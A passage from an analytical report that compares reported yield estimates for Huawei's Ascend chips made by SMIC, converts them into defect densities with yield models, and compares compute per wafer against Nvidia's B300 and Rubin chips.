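Most of these figures reached English-language readers secondhand. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) summarizes an article from ChosunBiz, a South Korean business news site. According to that article, SMIC had been mass-producing the Ascend 910B for more than half a year, and four out of five chips still had defects. SMIC had hoped to make 500,000 units a year, but its equipment kept failing and foreign suppliers were reluctant to service the machines.

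The Financial Times gave a more optimistic account in February 2025, reporting that better yields had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, according to Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Tsai and Li also cite press reports from September 2024 that gave very different yields for the 910B and the 910C. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a lower figure in 2025. Its industry sources also provided the only reported packaging yield, according to Zafar in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

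Three banks have published yield estimates. TechNode reports the estimate by Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities. Morgan Stanley's comes from the social media snippet that also gave the bank's die count. The newest is Goldman Sachs's, from August 2026. *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* (Kim, 2026) cites it from the South China Morning Post.

Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* repeats a Bloomberg yield figure for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer that uses N+2. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) gives a yield estimate for N+3 and N+4, and says that N+2 has the best yield of any advanced process in China.

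| Date | Origin | Reported by | Chip | Process | Yield | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ChosunBiz | TrendForce | Ascend 910B | 7 nm | about 20% | Observed |
| September 2024 | Press reports | Tsai and Li | Ascend 910B | Not given | 50% | Observed |
| September 2024 | Press reports | Tsai and Li | Ascend 910C | Not given | 20% | Observed |
| February 2025 | Financial Times | Tsai and Li | Ascend 910C | N+2 | nearly 40% | Observed; target of 60% |
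| 2025 | CSIS | Zafar | "Fully functional" chips | 7 nm | 20% | Observed |
| 2025 | CSIS | Zafar | Ascend 910C | Packaging | about 75% | Observed |
| May 2025 | Mizuho | TechNode | Ascend 910C | 7 nm | about 30% | Analyst's estimate |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Zafar | Ascend 910B | 7 nm | 30% at end of 2025 | Forecast |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Zafar | Ascend dies | 7 nm | 70% in 2027 | Forecast |
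| October 2025 | Two reports | IFP | Ascend chips | Not given | 5–20% | Range of estimates |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | Tom's Hardware | Cambricon's largest dies | N+2 | about 20% | Observed |
| December 2025 | TrendForce | TrendForce | None named | N+3 and N+4 | about 20% | Estimate |
| August 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Kim | None named | 7 nm and below | 23% in 2026 | Model estimate |
| August 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Kim | None named | 7 nm and below | 50% in 2030, 75% in 2035 | Forecast |

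"Observed" means only that the source presented the figure as a current result. Nobody has published test data to support one.

The table leaves out two rumours about SMIC's "5 nm" process, neither of which gives a die size. A Korean press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki gave an expected yield of around 30%. Wccftech covered a tipster's claim of 60% to 70%, but another tipster, citing a source in China, said the claim was invented.

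The reported yields do not improve steadily. They start at 20%, reach 50% three months later, return to 20% in 2025 and stand at 23% in 2026. Yields normally rise when a fab runs the same process for two years, so much of this scatter probably comes from sources counting different things.

### What counts as a working chip

CSIS's figure covers "fully functional" chips, which probably means dies on which everything works. Most of the other sources don't define yield. The definition matters because an AI chip contains many copies of the same core, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the die as a slower product. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon could save some of its failed dies this way. Huawei probably does the same with the Ascend 950.

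Disabling faulty cores could by itself raise a reported yield from 20% to about 40%. Suppose a wafer holds 80 Ascend 910B dies, 20% of them free of defects. The 910B has 25 AI cores, which we assume cover half the die. If defects fall at random, 16 dies are perfect, and among those with no faults outside the cores, about 13 have one faulty core and about 5 have two. Huawei could report a yield of 20% if it counted only the perfect dies, or 43% if it also counted the 18 it could sell with their faulty cores disabled.

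Yield could also be measured after packaging. If Huawei joined those 34 dies into 17 pairs and 75% of the packages survived, it would have about 13 finished 910Cs, or 32% of the 40 that the wafer could have supplied with perfect yield. Depending on the definition, the figures of about 20%, 30% and 40% published in 2025 could therefore all describe the same wafer, though there is no evidence that they do.

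The reports from September 2024 are harder to explain unless their definitions of yield differ. The 910B and 910C use the same compute die, so defects on the wafer can't account for yields of 50% for one and 20% for the other. If the packaging plant had paired untested dies, only a quarter of the pairs would have been good, and a packaging yield of 80% would have reduced the total to 20%. But a plant would normally test the dies first, and the packaging yield would then have to be as low as 40% to give the same total. Such a poor result is possible because the 910C was not yet in volume production.

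The Financial Times figure is similarly ambiguous. If "nearly 40%" is the share of possible 910Cs that become working products, and 75% survive packaging, then about 53% of the dies must have worked. If it is the die yield, the same packaging losses leave 30% of possible 910Cs, which matches Mizuho's estimate.

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies also makes reported yields harder to interpret. Patel and colleagues think Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025. A yield calculated across all 910Cs would include dies from TSMC's more mature process and overstate SMIC's yield. Tsai and Li describe the 910C simply as an SMIC product, so it is unclear from their article which dies the yield figure covers.

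Salvaged dies also affect the performance term in the compute-per-wafer formula. An Ascend 950 with 28 active cores does about 78% as much arithmetic as one with 36 at the same clock speed. Multiplying a yield that includes salvaged dies by the peak speed of the full version would therefore overstate compute per wafer. Using a yield that counts only perfect dies would understate it, because that yield leaves out slower chips that customers still use.

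### Packaging yield

CSIS's sources said that roughly 75% of Ascend 910Cs survived advanced packaging. CSIS applied this rate to the dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC, which it put at more than two million, enough for a million 910Cs. Packaging losses reduce that million to the "750,000" in the title of Zafar's article. The 75% rate therefore describes assembly lines that probably worked largely with TSMC's dies. It should apply reasonably well to SMIC's dies if the plant tests them before packaging, because a good die from either fab goes through the same assembly steps.

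It is also close to the 80% that Epoch AI assumes. The choice between them changes the number of finished chips by about 7%, far less than the choice between die yields of 20% and 40% does. Patel and colleagues don't state their packaging yield in the text, but they set it below those of ASE and Amkor, two large packaging companies.

Some calculations omit packaging losses. Zafar writes that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would produce 400,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is correct for 80 dies per wafer and two dies per package, but at CSIS's own packaging yield of 75%, only 300,000 would work.

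When a package fails, the good dies and memory in it are lost too. Epoch AI expects failures to become more likely as Huawei puts more logic dies and memory stacks into each package, because each added part can cause assembly to fail. CSIS's 75% packaging yield could therefore be too high for later Ascends, unless the packaging plants improve as the designs become more complex.

### The interests behind the figures

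Unnamed insiders may know the true yield, but outsiders can't check their figures or tell which definition of yield they are using. Insiders have also been a poor guide to volume. Alongside the 40% yield, Tsai and Li report a plan for 400,000 Ascends in 2025. Patel and colleagues later estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000, though their total includes chips with TSMC's dies. People at Huawei also have a reason to describe its production as profitable and improving, because customers must decide whether to build their systems around its chips.

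Banks publish forecasts for investors and may trade shares in the companies they analyse, but a larger problem is that the original reports are not public. Zafar's account of the Morgan Stanley snippet gives SMIC's expected 2025 revenue from Ascend chips as RMB58.5 million and the price of a 910B as RMB50,000. That revenue would pay for only 1,170 chips, so at least one figure was almost certainly misreported.

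The banks' forecasts also conflict. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to reach a 70% yield in 2027, while Goldman Sachs forecasts 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. The two banks may not be forecasting yields for the same chips, but Goldman's later forecast gives little support to the rapid improvement Morgan Stanley expected.

Think tanks use yields to argue about export policy. IFP opposes selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's B300. Supporters say the sales would take customers from Huawei, and IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to serve those customers anyway. A low yield strengthens that reply. IFP uses a yield of 12.5%, the midpoint of its range, although the Financial Times and Mizuho had already published figures of 40% and 30%. IFP calculates that the United States and its partners have 170 to 180 times China's effective capacity for advanced logic. With a yield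 of 30% instead of 12.5%, that would fall to between 70 and 76 times.

Patel and colleagues also favour strict controls, but they argue that SMIC can already make more dies than Huawei can get memory for. They call their yield estimates conservative and think SMIC will probably exceed them. Nvidia, which IFP says lobbied to sell the B30A, benefits commercially if officials believe that Huawei is a strong competitor. People on both sides of the debate therefore have reasons to favour particular yield estimates, and even those who agree on policy don't always favour the same one.

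These interests don't show that any figure is false. Most estimates of current yield for large dies on N+2 fall between 20% and 40%, and they come from sources with different motives. The 5% at the bottom of IFP's range and the 50% from September 2024 are possible but have less support.

### Converting yield into defect density

The simplest way to convert a yield into a defect density, and so correct it for die area, is the Poisson model:

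*Y = e^(−AD)*

Here Y is the die yield, A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The product AD is the average number of defects on a die. If defects fall independently and at random, e^(−AD) is the probability that a die has none.

Rearranging the formula gives the defect density, D = −ln(Y) ÷ A. The Ascend 910B's compute die is 665.6 mm², or 6.656 cm². If 20% of the dies work, they average 1.61 fatal defects each, and the defect density is 1.61 ÷ 6.656, or 0.24 per cm². At that density, 400 mm² dies would average 0.97 fatal defects each, and about 38% would have none.

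The table does the same for the other reported yields. The last column gives the yield of a 137 mm² phone chip, the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020.

| Yield of a 665.6 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Yield of a 137 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (IFP's average) | 0.31 | 29% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.24 | 38% | 72% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 49% | 78% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 58% | 83% |
| 70% (forecast for 2027) | 0.05 | 81% | 93% |

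Doubling the yield of the large die from 20% to 40% requires cutting defect density by only 43%. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a rise from 30% to 70% in two years would require SMIC to cut defect density by about 70%.

Smaller dies help most when defect density is high. At 0.24 defects per cm², a wafer yields about 16 good 910B dies or 54 good dies of 400 mm², and the smaller dies contain about twice as much working silicon in total. At 0.05 defects per cm², they contain only about a quarter more. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes. The Poisson model supports the claim about yields.

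### Clustered defects and slow dies

Defects don't always fall independently. A scratch, or a machine that sheds particles, can leave many in one part of the wafer. Several defects then land on the same die, which a single one would have ruined anyway, and more of the other dies escape. The negative binomial model allows for this:

*Y = (1 + AD ÷ α)^(−α)*

The parameter α describes the clustering. Low values mean strong clustering, and as α becomes very large the formula approaches the Poisson model. SMIC has not published a value, but α = 2 illustrates fairly strong clustering. A yield of 20% on the 910B then implies 0.37 defects per cm², compared with 0.24 in the Poisson model, and the predicted yield for a 400 mm² die falls from 38% to 33%. If the 910B's yield is 40%, the prediction falls from 58% to 55%.

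Clustering therefore makes a modest difference when the two dies are fairly similar in size, but it matters more when the yield of a small die is used to predict that of a very large one.

A die can also fail without having a fatal defect. Tom's Hardware counts dies that miss their clock speed or voltage targets as failures, and making the die smaller won't necessarily prevent these. If a fifth of dies failed for such reasons whatever their size, a yield of 20% on the 910B would imply about 35% for a 400 mm² die, slightly less than the 38% implied if defects caused every failure. The defect densities in the table are best read as effective values that attribute every failure to a defect.

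### The phone-chip comparison

SMIC makes phone chips on the same processes, so their yields can be used as a rough check. The 70% yield that Epoch AI assumed for the Kirin 9020 implies 0.26 defects per cm². At that defect rate, the Poisson model gives a yield of 12% for an 800 mm² die, which matches Epoch AI's figure, and 18% for the 910B, which is close to the 20% reported by ChosunBiz and CSIS.

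The agreement shows that a poor yield on AI dies is compatible with a healthy phone business on the same process. It doesn't confirm the 20%, because the 70% is an assumption. If 83% of the Kirin dies worked, the same calculation would give 40% for the 910B. Clustering also changes the result considerably. With α = 2, a phone yield of 70% implies 22% for an 800 mm² die and 26% for the 910B. A reliable yield figure for a Kirin chip would narrow the range for AI chips, but analysts would still disagree about which yield model to use.

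Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gives a relatively low share of its capacity to Ascend dies, partly because small phone processors make better business sense. The difference in yield helps explain this. At 0.24 defects per cm², about 72% of Kirin dies would work, compared with 20% of 910B dies, so much less of each phone wafer would be wasted.

### Yields on N+3

The predicted yields of 38% to 58% for a 400 mm² die assume that SMIC makes it on the same process as the 910B. The Ascend 950's compute dies are about that size, but Epoch AI places them on N+3, which probably has a higher defect density than N+2.

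TrendForce's estimate of about 20% for N+3 and N+4 is the most direct evidence, but it comes without a die size. It can't rest entirely on production experience either, since Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend on N+4 until late 2028. What the figure implies for the 950 depends heavily on which die TrendForce had in mind:

| If the 20% applies to | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
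| A phone die of 140 mm² | 1.15 | 1% |
| A 400 mm² die | 0.40 | 20% |
| A die of 665.6 mm² | 0.24 | 38% |

The reading that the 20% yield describes a phone die is very hard to reconcile with reported production. At a yield of 1%, a wafer would supply between one and two good dies, less than one Ascend 950 on average. Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei plans to ship 750,000 units of one version of the 950 in 2026. At that yield, those units would require more than a million wafers, even if none were lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total capacity for advanced processes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. Unless the shipment plan is fictional or the 950 uses another process, the 20% must describe a larger die.

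The same reasoning applies to Goldman Sachs's 23%, which UDLAP Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* describes as the yield of SMIC's advanced nodes in general. If it were the yield for 140 mm² phone dies, only about one 910B die in a thousand would work. It is more plausibly a yield for AI chips, or an average that includes them. If it applies to dies the size of the 910B's, it implies 0.22 defects per cm² and a yield of 41% at 400 mm². If Goldman meant dies like the 950's, 23% is already the yield at that size, and it nearly matches TrendForce's estimate.

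A reasonable yield range for the 950's compute die is therefore about 20% to 58%. The low end takes TrendForce's estimate as the yield of a 400 mm² die on N+3. The high end assumes that N+3 already has a defect rate as low as N+2's, based on the Financial Times's reporting, which is optimistic for such a new process. At 143 gross dies per wafer, this range gives 29 to 82 good dies, enough for 14 to 41 packages before assembly losses.

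## Calculated compute per wafer, compared with Nvidia's chips

Before packaging losses, a SMIC wafer of Ascend 950s provides between 7 and 21 H100e of compute. A TSMC wafer of Nvidia's B300s provides between 41 and 55 H100e, and a TSMC wafer of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips provides between 159 and 212.

### Chip specifications

The best figure for the Ascend 910C is derived from Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system of 384 of these chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the system's performance as 300 PFLOP/s in dense BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16. That is 781 TFLOP/s per chip, or 0.79 H100e. IFP rates the proposed B30A at 2.2 times the 910C, which implies a higher figure of about 850 TFLOP/s, while IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) rates the H200 32% above the 910C, which implies a lower figure of about 750.

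Huawei's roadmap lists the Ascend 950 at 1 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 2 in FP4, but its product pages suggest that customers will get chips at two speeds. Huawei lists a 1,024-chip system at up to 1,000 PFLOP/s in FP8, which is close to the roadmap figure per chip. It lists a server with eight 950DTs, the version with faster memory, at 6.43 PFLOP/s, or 0.80 per chip. The Atlas 350, the first card to use the 950, has the same reduced speed, 1.56 PFLOP/s in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Both reduced speeds match the version with 28 of its 36 AI cores active.

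SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the B300 at 13,500 TFLOP/s in FP4 and about 4,500 in FP8. Nvidia lists 15,000 in FP4 for the higher-power version of the chip in its large racks. This section uses the 13,500 figure.

For Rubin, Nvidia lists 35 PFLOP/s in FP4, 17.5 in FP8 and 4 in FP16, all dense. It more prominently advertises 50 PFLOP/s in FP4, which it labels sparse. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, explain that the chip reaches 50 only if enough of the numbers it processes happen to be zero, and report that many engineers doubt this will work well.

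| Chip | Process | FP16 (PFLOP/s) | FP8 (PFLOP/s) | FP4 (PFLOP/s) | H100e per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | SMIC N+2 | 0.78 | none | none | 0.79 |
| Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | about 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 4 nm-class | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B300 | TSMC 4 nm-class | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 2.27 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3 nm-class | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 8.84 |

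The last column uses FP8 for every chip except the 910C. The choice of number format matters most for Rubin, which is equivalent to 8.8 H100s in FP8 but only 4.0 in FP16.

The die sizes come from the earlier measurements. Nvidia doesn't publish an exact area for Rubin's two compute dies, but it now describes them as "reticle limited", meaning as large as a scanner can print. This supports the earlier assumption of about 850 mm² each. Epoch AI's cost model of the B200, the B300's predecessor, uses about 800 mm² per Blackwell die. Using that size would raise the B300 figures below by about 8%.

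### Results for each wafer

A wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies, enough for 40 two-die packages. Each package provides 0.79 H100e, so a defect-free wafer would provide 31.6 H100e. At a die yield of 30%, 24 dies work, enough for 12 packages or 9.5 H100e.

A wafer fits 143 of the 950's smaller dies. With no defects, they would make 71.5 two-die packages of 0.505 H100e each, or 36.1 H100e in total. The table's yields of 38%, 49% and 58% are what the Poisson model predicts for a 400 mm² die if SMIC's yields on the 910C's die are 20%, 30% and 40%. The 950's 20% row is the pessimistic case, in which N+3 has many more defects than N+2. For Nvidia's chips, the table uses yields of 60% to 80%, the range IFP considers likely for Blackwell.

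| Chip | Die yield | Packages per wafer | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 100% | 40 | 31.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 20% | 8 | 6.3 |
| Ascend 910C | 30% | 12 | 9.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 40% | 16 | 12.6 |
| Ascend 950 | 100% | 71.5 | 36.1 |
| Ascend 950 | 20% | 14 | 7.2 |
| Ascend 950 | 38% | 27 | 13.7 |
| Ascend 950 | 49% | 35 | 17.7 |
| Ascend 950 | 58% | 41 | 20.9 |
| Nvidia H100 | 100% | 63 | 63 |
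| Nvidia H100 | 60–80% | 38–50 | 38–50 |
| Nvidia B300 | 100% | 30 | 68 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60–80% | 18–24 | 41–55 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 100% | 30 | 265 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 60–80% | 18–24 | 159–212 |

None of these figures includes packaging losses, which affect both companies. At the 75% packaging yield reported for the 910C, the 950's 17.7 H100e falls to 13.3. Epoch AI's B200 model uses a packaging yield of between 65% and 95% for TSMC, so the losses could be similar, and omitting them changes the comparison much less than it changes the totals.

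The yields for Nvidia's chips are also estimates. Epoch AI's model uses die yields from 40% to 70% for Blackwell, with 60% the most likely, so IFP's range of 60% to 80% may be a little high. Rubin uses a newer process, so there is less reason to expect yields in that range. Even at a 40% yield, a Rubin wafer would give 106 H100e.

The 950 figures may be too low, because the Poisson yields include only perfect dies. If AI cores cover half of each die, then at the defect density behind the 49% figure, about another 17% of the dies would have one faulty core and no other fault. Those 25 dies would make about 12 of the slower packages that Huawei already sells, raising the wafer's total from 17.7 to about 23 H100e. Nvidia's yields probably already include dies salvaged in this way. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia prints 91 cores on Vera, the processor that accompanies Rubin, and uses 88.

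A B300 has more than twice the FP8 computing power of an H100, but a wafer of B300s has only about 8% more than a wafer of H100s. Both chips use TSMC's 4 nm-class technology, and most of the B300's extra FP8 speed comes from having two large dies instead of one. In a slide, Nvidia (2025) advertises four times the computing power per unit of area of Hopper, the H100's generation, but that ratio is correct only if the newer chip's FP4 speed is compared with the older one's FP8 speed.

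### Speed per square millimetre and yield

The gap in compute per wafer depends on three factors: the speed of each square millimetre of logic die, the share of the wafer that ends up in whole dies, and the share of those dies that work. The H100 does 2.43 TFLOP/s of FP8 arithmetic per mm² and the 950 does 1.25, so Nvidia's silicon is 1.9 times as fast. The 950's smaller dies waste less of the wafer's edge, which reduces the gap by about a tenth. If 70% of the H100's dies work and 49% of the 950's do, the difference in yield multiplies the gap by 1.43. Together, the three factors give an H100 wafer 2.5 times the compute of a 950 wafer.

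The table repeats the calculation for other pairs. It uses 70% for Nvidia, 49% for the 950 and 30% for the 910C.

| Comparison | Format | Speed per mm² | Use of wafer area | Die yield | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and 910C | FP16 | 2.07 | 0.96 | 2.33 | 4.7 |
| B300 and 910C | FP16 | 2.26 | 0.96 | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| H100 and 950 | FP8 | 1.94 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| B300 and 950 | FP8 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 2.7 |
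| B300 and 950 | FP4 | 3.18 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 4.0 |
| Rubin and 950 | FP16 | 3.76 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 4.8 |
| Rubin and 950 | FP8 or FP4 | 8.24 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 10.5 |

Yield and speed contribute about equally to the 910C's gap with Nvidia's chips in compute per wafer. Speed contributes more to the 950's gap, and accounts for nearly all of it when the comparison is with Rubin. Even if SMIC's yield on the 950 were 100%, a Rubin wafer at 70% yield would provide five times as much FP8 compute.

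The totals are uncertain mainly because the 950's yield is uncertain. With the highest yield for SMIC and the lowest for TSMC, a B300 wafer provides twice as much FP8 compute as a 950 wafer, and a Rubin wafer provides about eight times as much. With the opposite assumptions, the ratios are about 8 and 29.

The 950's yield factor also understates SMIC's gap with TSMC, because the dies differ in size. If SMIC yields 49% on 400 mm² dies, it would yield only about 21% on 850 mm² dies at the same defect density. A TSMC process that yields 70% on 850 mm² dies would yield about 85% on 400 mm² dies. The implied defect densities are 0.18 per cm² for SMIC and 0.04 per cm² for TSMC, more than a fourfold difference.

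These per-wafer ratios are much smaller than the usual per-chip ratios. A B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 speed of a 950, and a Rubin has 17.5 times. But each Nvidia chip contains more than twice as much logic silicon as a 950, so fewer fit on a wafer. Before accounting for defects, a wafer of B300s has 2.8 times the FP4 speed of a wafer of 950s, and a wafer of Rubins has 7.3 times.

### FP8 and FP4

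The gap between the 950 and the B300 is 1.5 times as large in FP4 as in FP8, because the 950 is twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8 and the B300 is three times as fast. The B300 gains more because Nvidia raised the FP4 speed of the older B200 by half and left its FP8 speed unchanged. Rubin, like the 950, is exactly twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its gap to the 950 is the same in both formats.

The fairer format for comparison depends on how the chips will be used. IFP's December 2025 report on Hopper chips argued for FP8 because leading AI companies mostly used it, even on chips that supported FP4, and IFP knew of none that had trained a large model in a way that benefited from FP4's extra speed. Chips without an FP4 mode can also get part of FP4's benefit when running trained models, by storing the model's numbers in 4 bits and calculating in 8. IFP expected FP4 use to grow during 2026, which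 would make the FP4 ratio more relevant.

FP16 is the least favourable format for Rubin. Chu and colleagues attribute Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell in FP4 to 1.4 times as many processing blocks, arithmetic units twice as wide and a clock speed 25% higher. Nvidia widened the units only for FP8 and FP4, and the gain in FP16 is just 1.6-fold. Nvidia was betting that developers will move most of their work to the shorter formats. If a customer kept using FP16, the Rubin wafer's advantage over the 950 wafer would be about half as large.

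### How much of the speed gap comes from the process

SMIC's older process explains only part of the difference in speed per mm². Nvidia's last 7 nm data-centre chip was the A100 of 2020, which has an 826 mm² die made on TSMC's N7, according to Readly (2024). IFP's total processing performance figure for the A100, about 5,000, corresponds to 312 TFLOP/s in FP16, or 0.38 TFLOP/s per mm². The 910C reaches 0.59, so Huawei gets about 55% more FP16 speed per mm² of 7 nm-class silicon than Nvidia did.

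About 62 A100 dies fit on a wafer, so a wafer with 70% yield provides just under 14 H100e. A SMIC wafer of 950s would match that at a yield of 38% and exceed it at 49%. SMIC and Huawei are therefore probably near the peak computing power per wafer that TSMC and Nvidia reached in 2020.

Nvidia's chips then improved quickly, only partly because of denser silicon. Between the A100 and the H100, FP16 speed per mm² rose 3.2 times, although IFP's transistor densities for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes differ by only 24%. Rubin has about 60% more transistors than Blackwell (336 billion compared with 208 billion), but 3.5 times the FP4 speed of the first Blackwell chips. The rest of the improvement came from design, clock speed and higher power. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's maximum draw at 2,300 W, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 W for Blackwell.

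Huawei could copy some of this without better lithography, for example by widening its FP4 units. It would face tighter power limits, because an older process generally uses more energy per operation. So export controls on lithography can't explain all of the tenfold gap between Rubin and the 950, and a new Huawei design could narrow it without a change in SMIC's process.

### Why the Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C

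At 0.51 H100e, the 950 has 36% less peak computing power than the chip it follows. Analysts disagree about what that says of SMIC.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, McGuire writes that the decline may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make high-performing chips at scale. He adds that most or all of the earlier 910B and 910C chips may have come from TSMC. On this reading, SMIC couldn't make the 910C well, and the 950 reflects what it can make.

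Epoch AI attributes the decline to Huawei's decision to cut the compute silicon in each package from about 1,330 mm² to 800 mm². It thinks the likely reason was yield, because Huawei expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950 than it had for the 910C.

The areas support Epoch AI's explanation of why the 950 is slower than the 910C. The 950 has 40% less compute silicon and is 36% slower, so it is about 6% faster per square millimetre, a small gain for a process roughly a quarter denser. One reason the gain is small may be that Huawei used some of the 950's area for hardware that supports SIMT, the programming style used by Nvidia's software. This hardware makes the chip easier to program but does not raise its peak speed.

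If N+3 has the same defect density as N+2, the weaker chip gives far more compute per wafer:

| Defects per cm² | 910C die yield | 910C wafer (H100e) | 950 die yield | 950 wafer (H100e) | Advantage of the 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31.6 | 100% | 36.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.05 | 70% | 22.1 | 81% | 29.1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.14 | 40% | 12.6 | 58% | 20.9 | 1.7 times |
| 0.18 | 30% | 9.5 | 49% | 17.7 | 1.9 times |
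| 0.24 | 20% | 6.3 | 38% | 13.7 | 2.2 times |

Most of the advantage comes from yield, so it is largest when defects are common. The two readings are therefore partly compatible. Huawei's choice makes most sense if SMIC has many defects, as McGuire suspects. But the drop in speed per chip is not evidence that SMIC's wafers produce less computing power, and they may well produce more.

The 950's advantage over the 910C in compute per wafer could disappear if N+3 is much worse than N+2. If the 910C's dies have a 30% yield, the 950's dies would need a yield of about 26% to match the 910C's compute per wafer. At that yield, N+3's defect density would be almost twice N+2's. TrendForce estimates a yield of about 20% for N+3, which would put the 950 slightly below the 26% threshold if the estimate applies to dies of this size.

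With the smaller chip, Huawei needs 56% more packages to supply the same computing power, and each package needs memory and assembly. Because HBM is scarce, that is a poor trade unless good logic dies are scarce too. Huawei reduced the problem by giving the 950PR, the first version on sale, a slower kind of memory that is easier to obtain in China. The choice of a smaller chip also fits the view that Huawei expected SMIC's yields to be a serious constraint.

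A faster chip can provide less compute per wafer if its die is larger. The Ascend 910B was officially 80 TFLOP/s faster in FP16 than the original 910, though CSET attributes only three quarters of the increase to the hardware. The 910B's die is also 46% larger. If the 910B runs at half the speed of a 910C, or 390 TFLOP/s, subtracting the official difference puts the original at about 310 TFLOP/s. A wafer with no defects would then have provided about 38 PFLOP/s as original 910s and 31 PFLOP/s as 910Bs.

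### IFP's comparison by transistor density

IFP adjusted American and allied wafer capacity for transistor density, then for yield, to compare it with China's without using chip specifications. Its published result also includes the number of wafers, but its inputs are enough to calculate the gap per wafer.

For 2025, IFP lists the non-Chinese capacity at 7 nm and below as 35% at 7 nm, 37% at 5 nm, 28% at 3 nm and 7% at 2 nm. These shares sum to 107%. The first three make exactly 100% by themselves, so IFP may have added 2 nm without reducing the others. Dividing by 107 corrects for this:

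*(35 × 114 + 37 × 141 + 28 × 212 + 7 × 313) ÷ 107 ≈ 162 MTr/mm²*

SMIC's density in the same calculation is 89, so the average non-Chinese wafer is equivalent to 1.82 Chinese wafers before accounting for yield. IFP's yields of 60% for non-Chinese wafers and 12.5% for Chinese ones multiply this by 4.8, which makes the gap 8.7, or roughly ninefold. Without the correction for shares that sum to 107%, the gap would be 9.4, so the error has little effect. IFP's 2026 shares, which sum to 100%, include much more 2 nm capacity and raise the gap to 10.6.

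Most of the ninefold gap comes from the difference in yields. If SMIC's yield were 30% instead of 12.5%, the gap would be 3.6-fold. The 12.5% figure also assumes large dies like the 910C's, and the 950's smaller dies should have a higher yield on the same process.

The density adjustment, by contrast, understates Nvidia's advantage because it leaves out gains from design, clock speed and power. TSMC's 5 nm process, the closest in IFP's list to the B300's, has 1.6 times the density of SMIC's 89 million transistors per mm², but the B300 is 2.3 times as fast per mm² as the 910C in FP16. The adjustment misses much more for newer chips. Rubin's process is about twice as dense as N+3, but Rubin has eight times the 950's FP8 speed per mm².

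With IFP's own yields, the chips' specifications imply 41 H100e per B300 wafer and 4 per 910C wafer, a ratio of about ten. This is close to IFP's ratio of nine, but partly by coincidence. IFP's average includes denser 3 nm and 2 nm wafers that Nvidia did not use for Blackwell, which offsets some of the speed difference that density doesn't measure. The chips' specifications are a better measure of AI computing power, but density is a reasonable measure of how much logic of any kind a country can make, since most advanced wafers don't carry AI chips.

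### Larger packages and LogicFolding

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chips, the 960 and 970, but Epoch AI points out that improvements in the manufacturing process can't provide those gains. The 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970's N+4 process is only about 20% denser. Nearly all of the fourfold increase from the 950 to the 970 would have to come from larger dies or more dies per chip. If the design were otherwise unchanged, a 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of compute silicon, compared with 800 mm² in a 950.

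Compute per wafer would rise much less than compute per package. A 960 with twice as many of the same dies would use twice as much of the wafer, so a perfect wafer would still give about 36 H100e. A perfect wafer of 970s would give about 43. If Huawei used larger dies instead of more of them, yield would fall, offsetting some of that gain.

LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking logic dies on top of one another, has the same limitation. Huawei plans to split a circuit between two layers of silicon and join the layers with a dense grid of copper contacts. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process with two 5 nm-class layers. It plans to use the technique in phone chips first, and not in an Ascend until the 990 in 2030.

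Huawei measures transistor density by the area the finished two-layer stack covers. This makes sense for a phone, where space is short, but SMIC still has to print both layers, so a stack covering 400 mm² uses up to 800 mm² of processed wafer. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip raises density from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm². Two full layers at the old density would give 310 million per mm², so the increase doesn't require more transistors per square millimetre of wafer.

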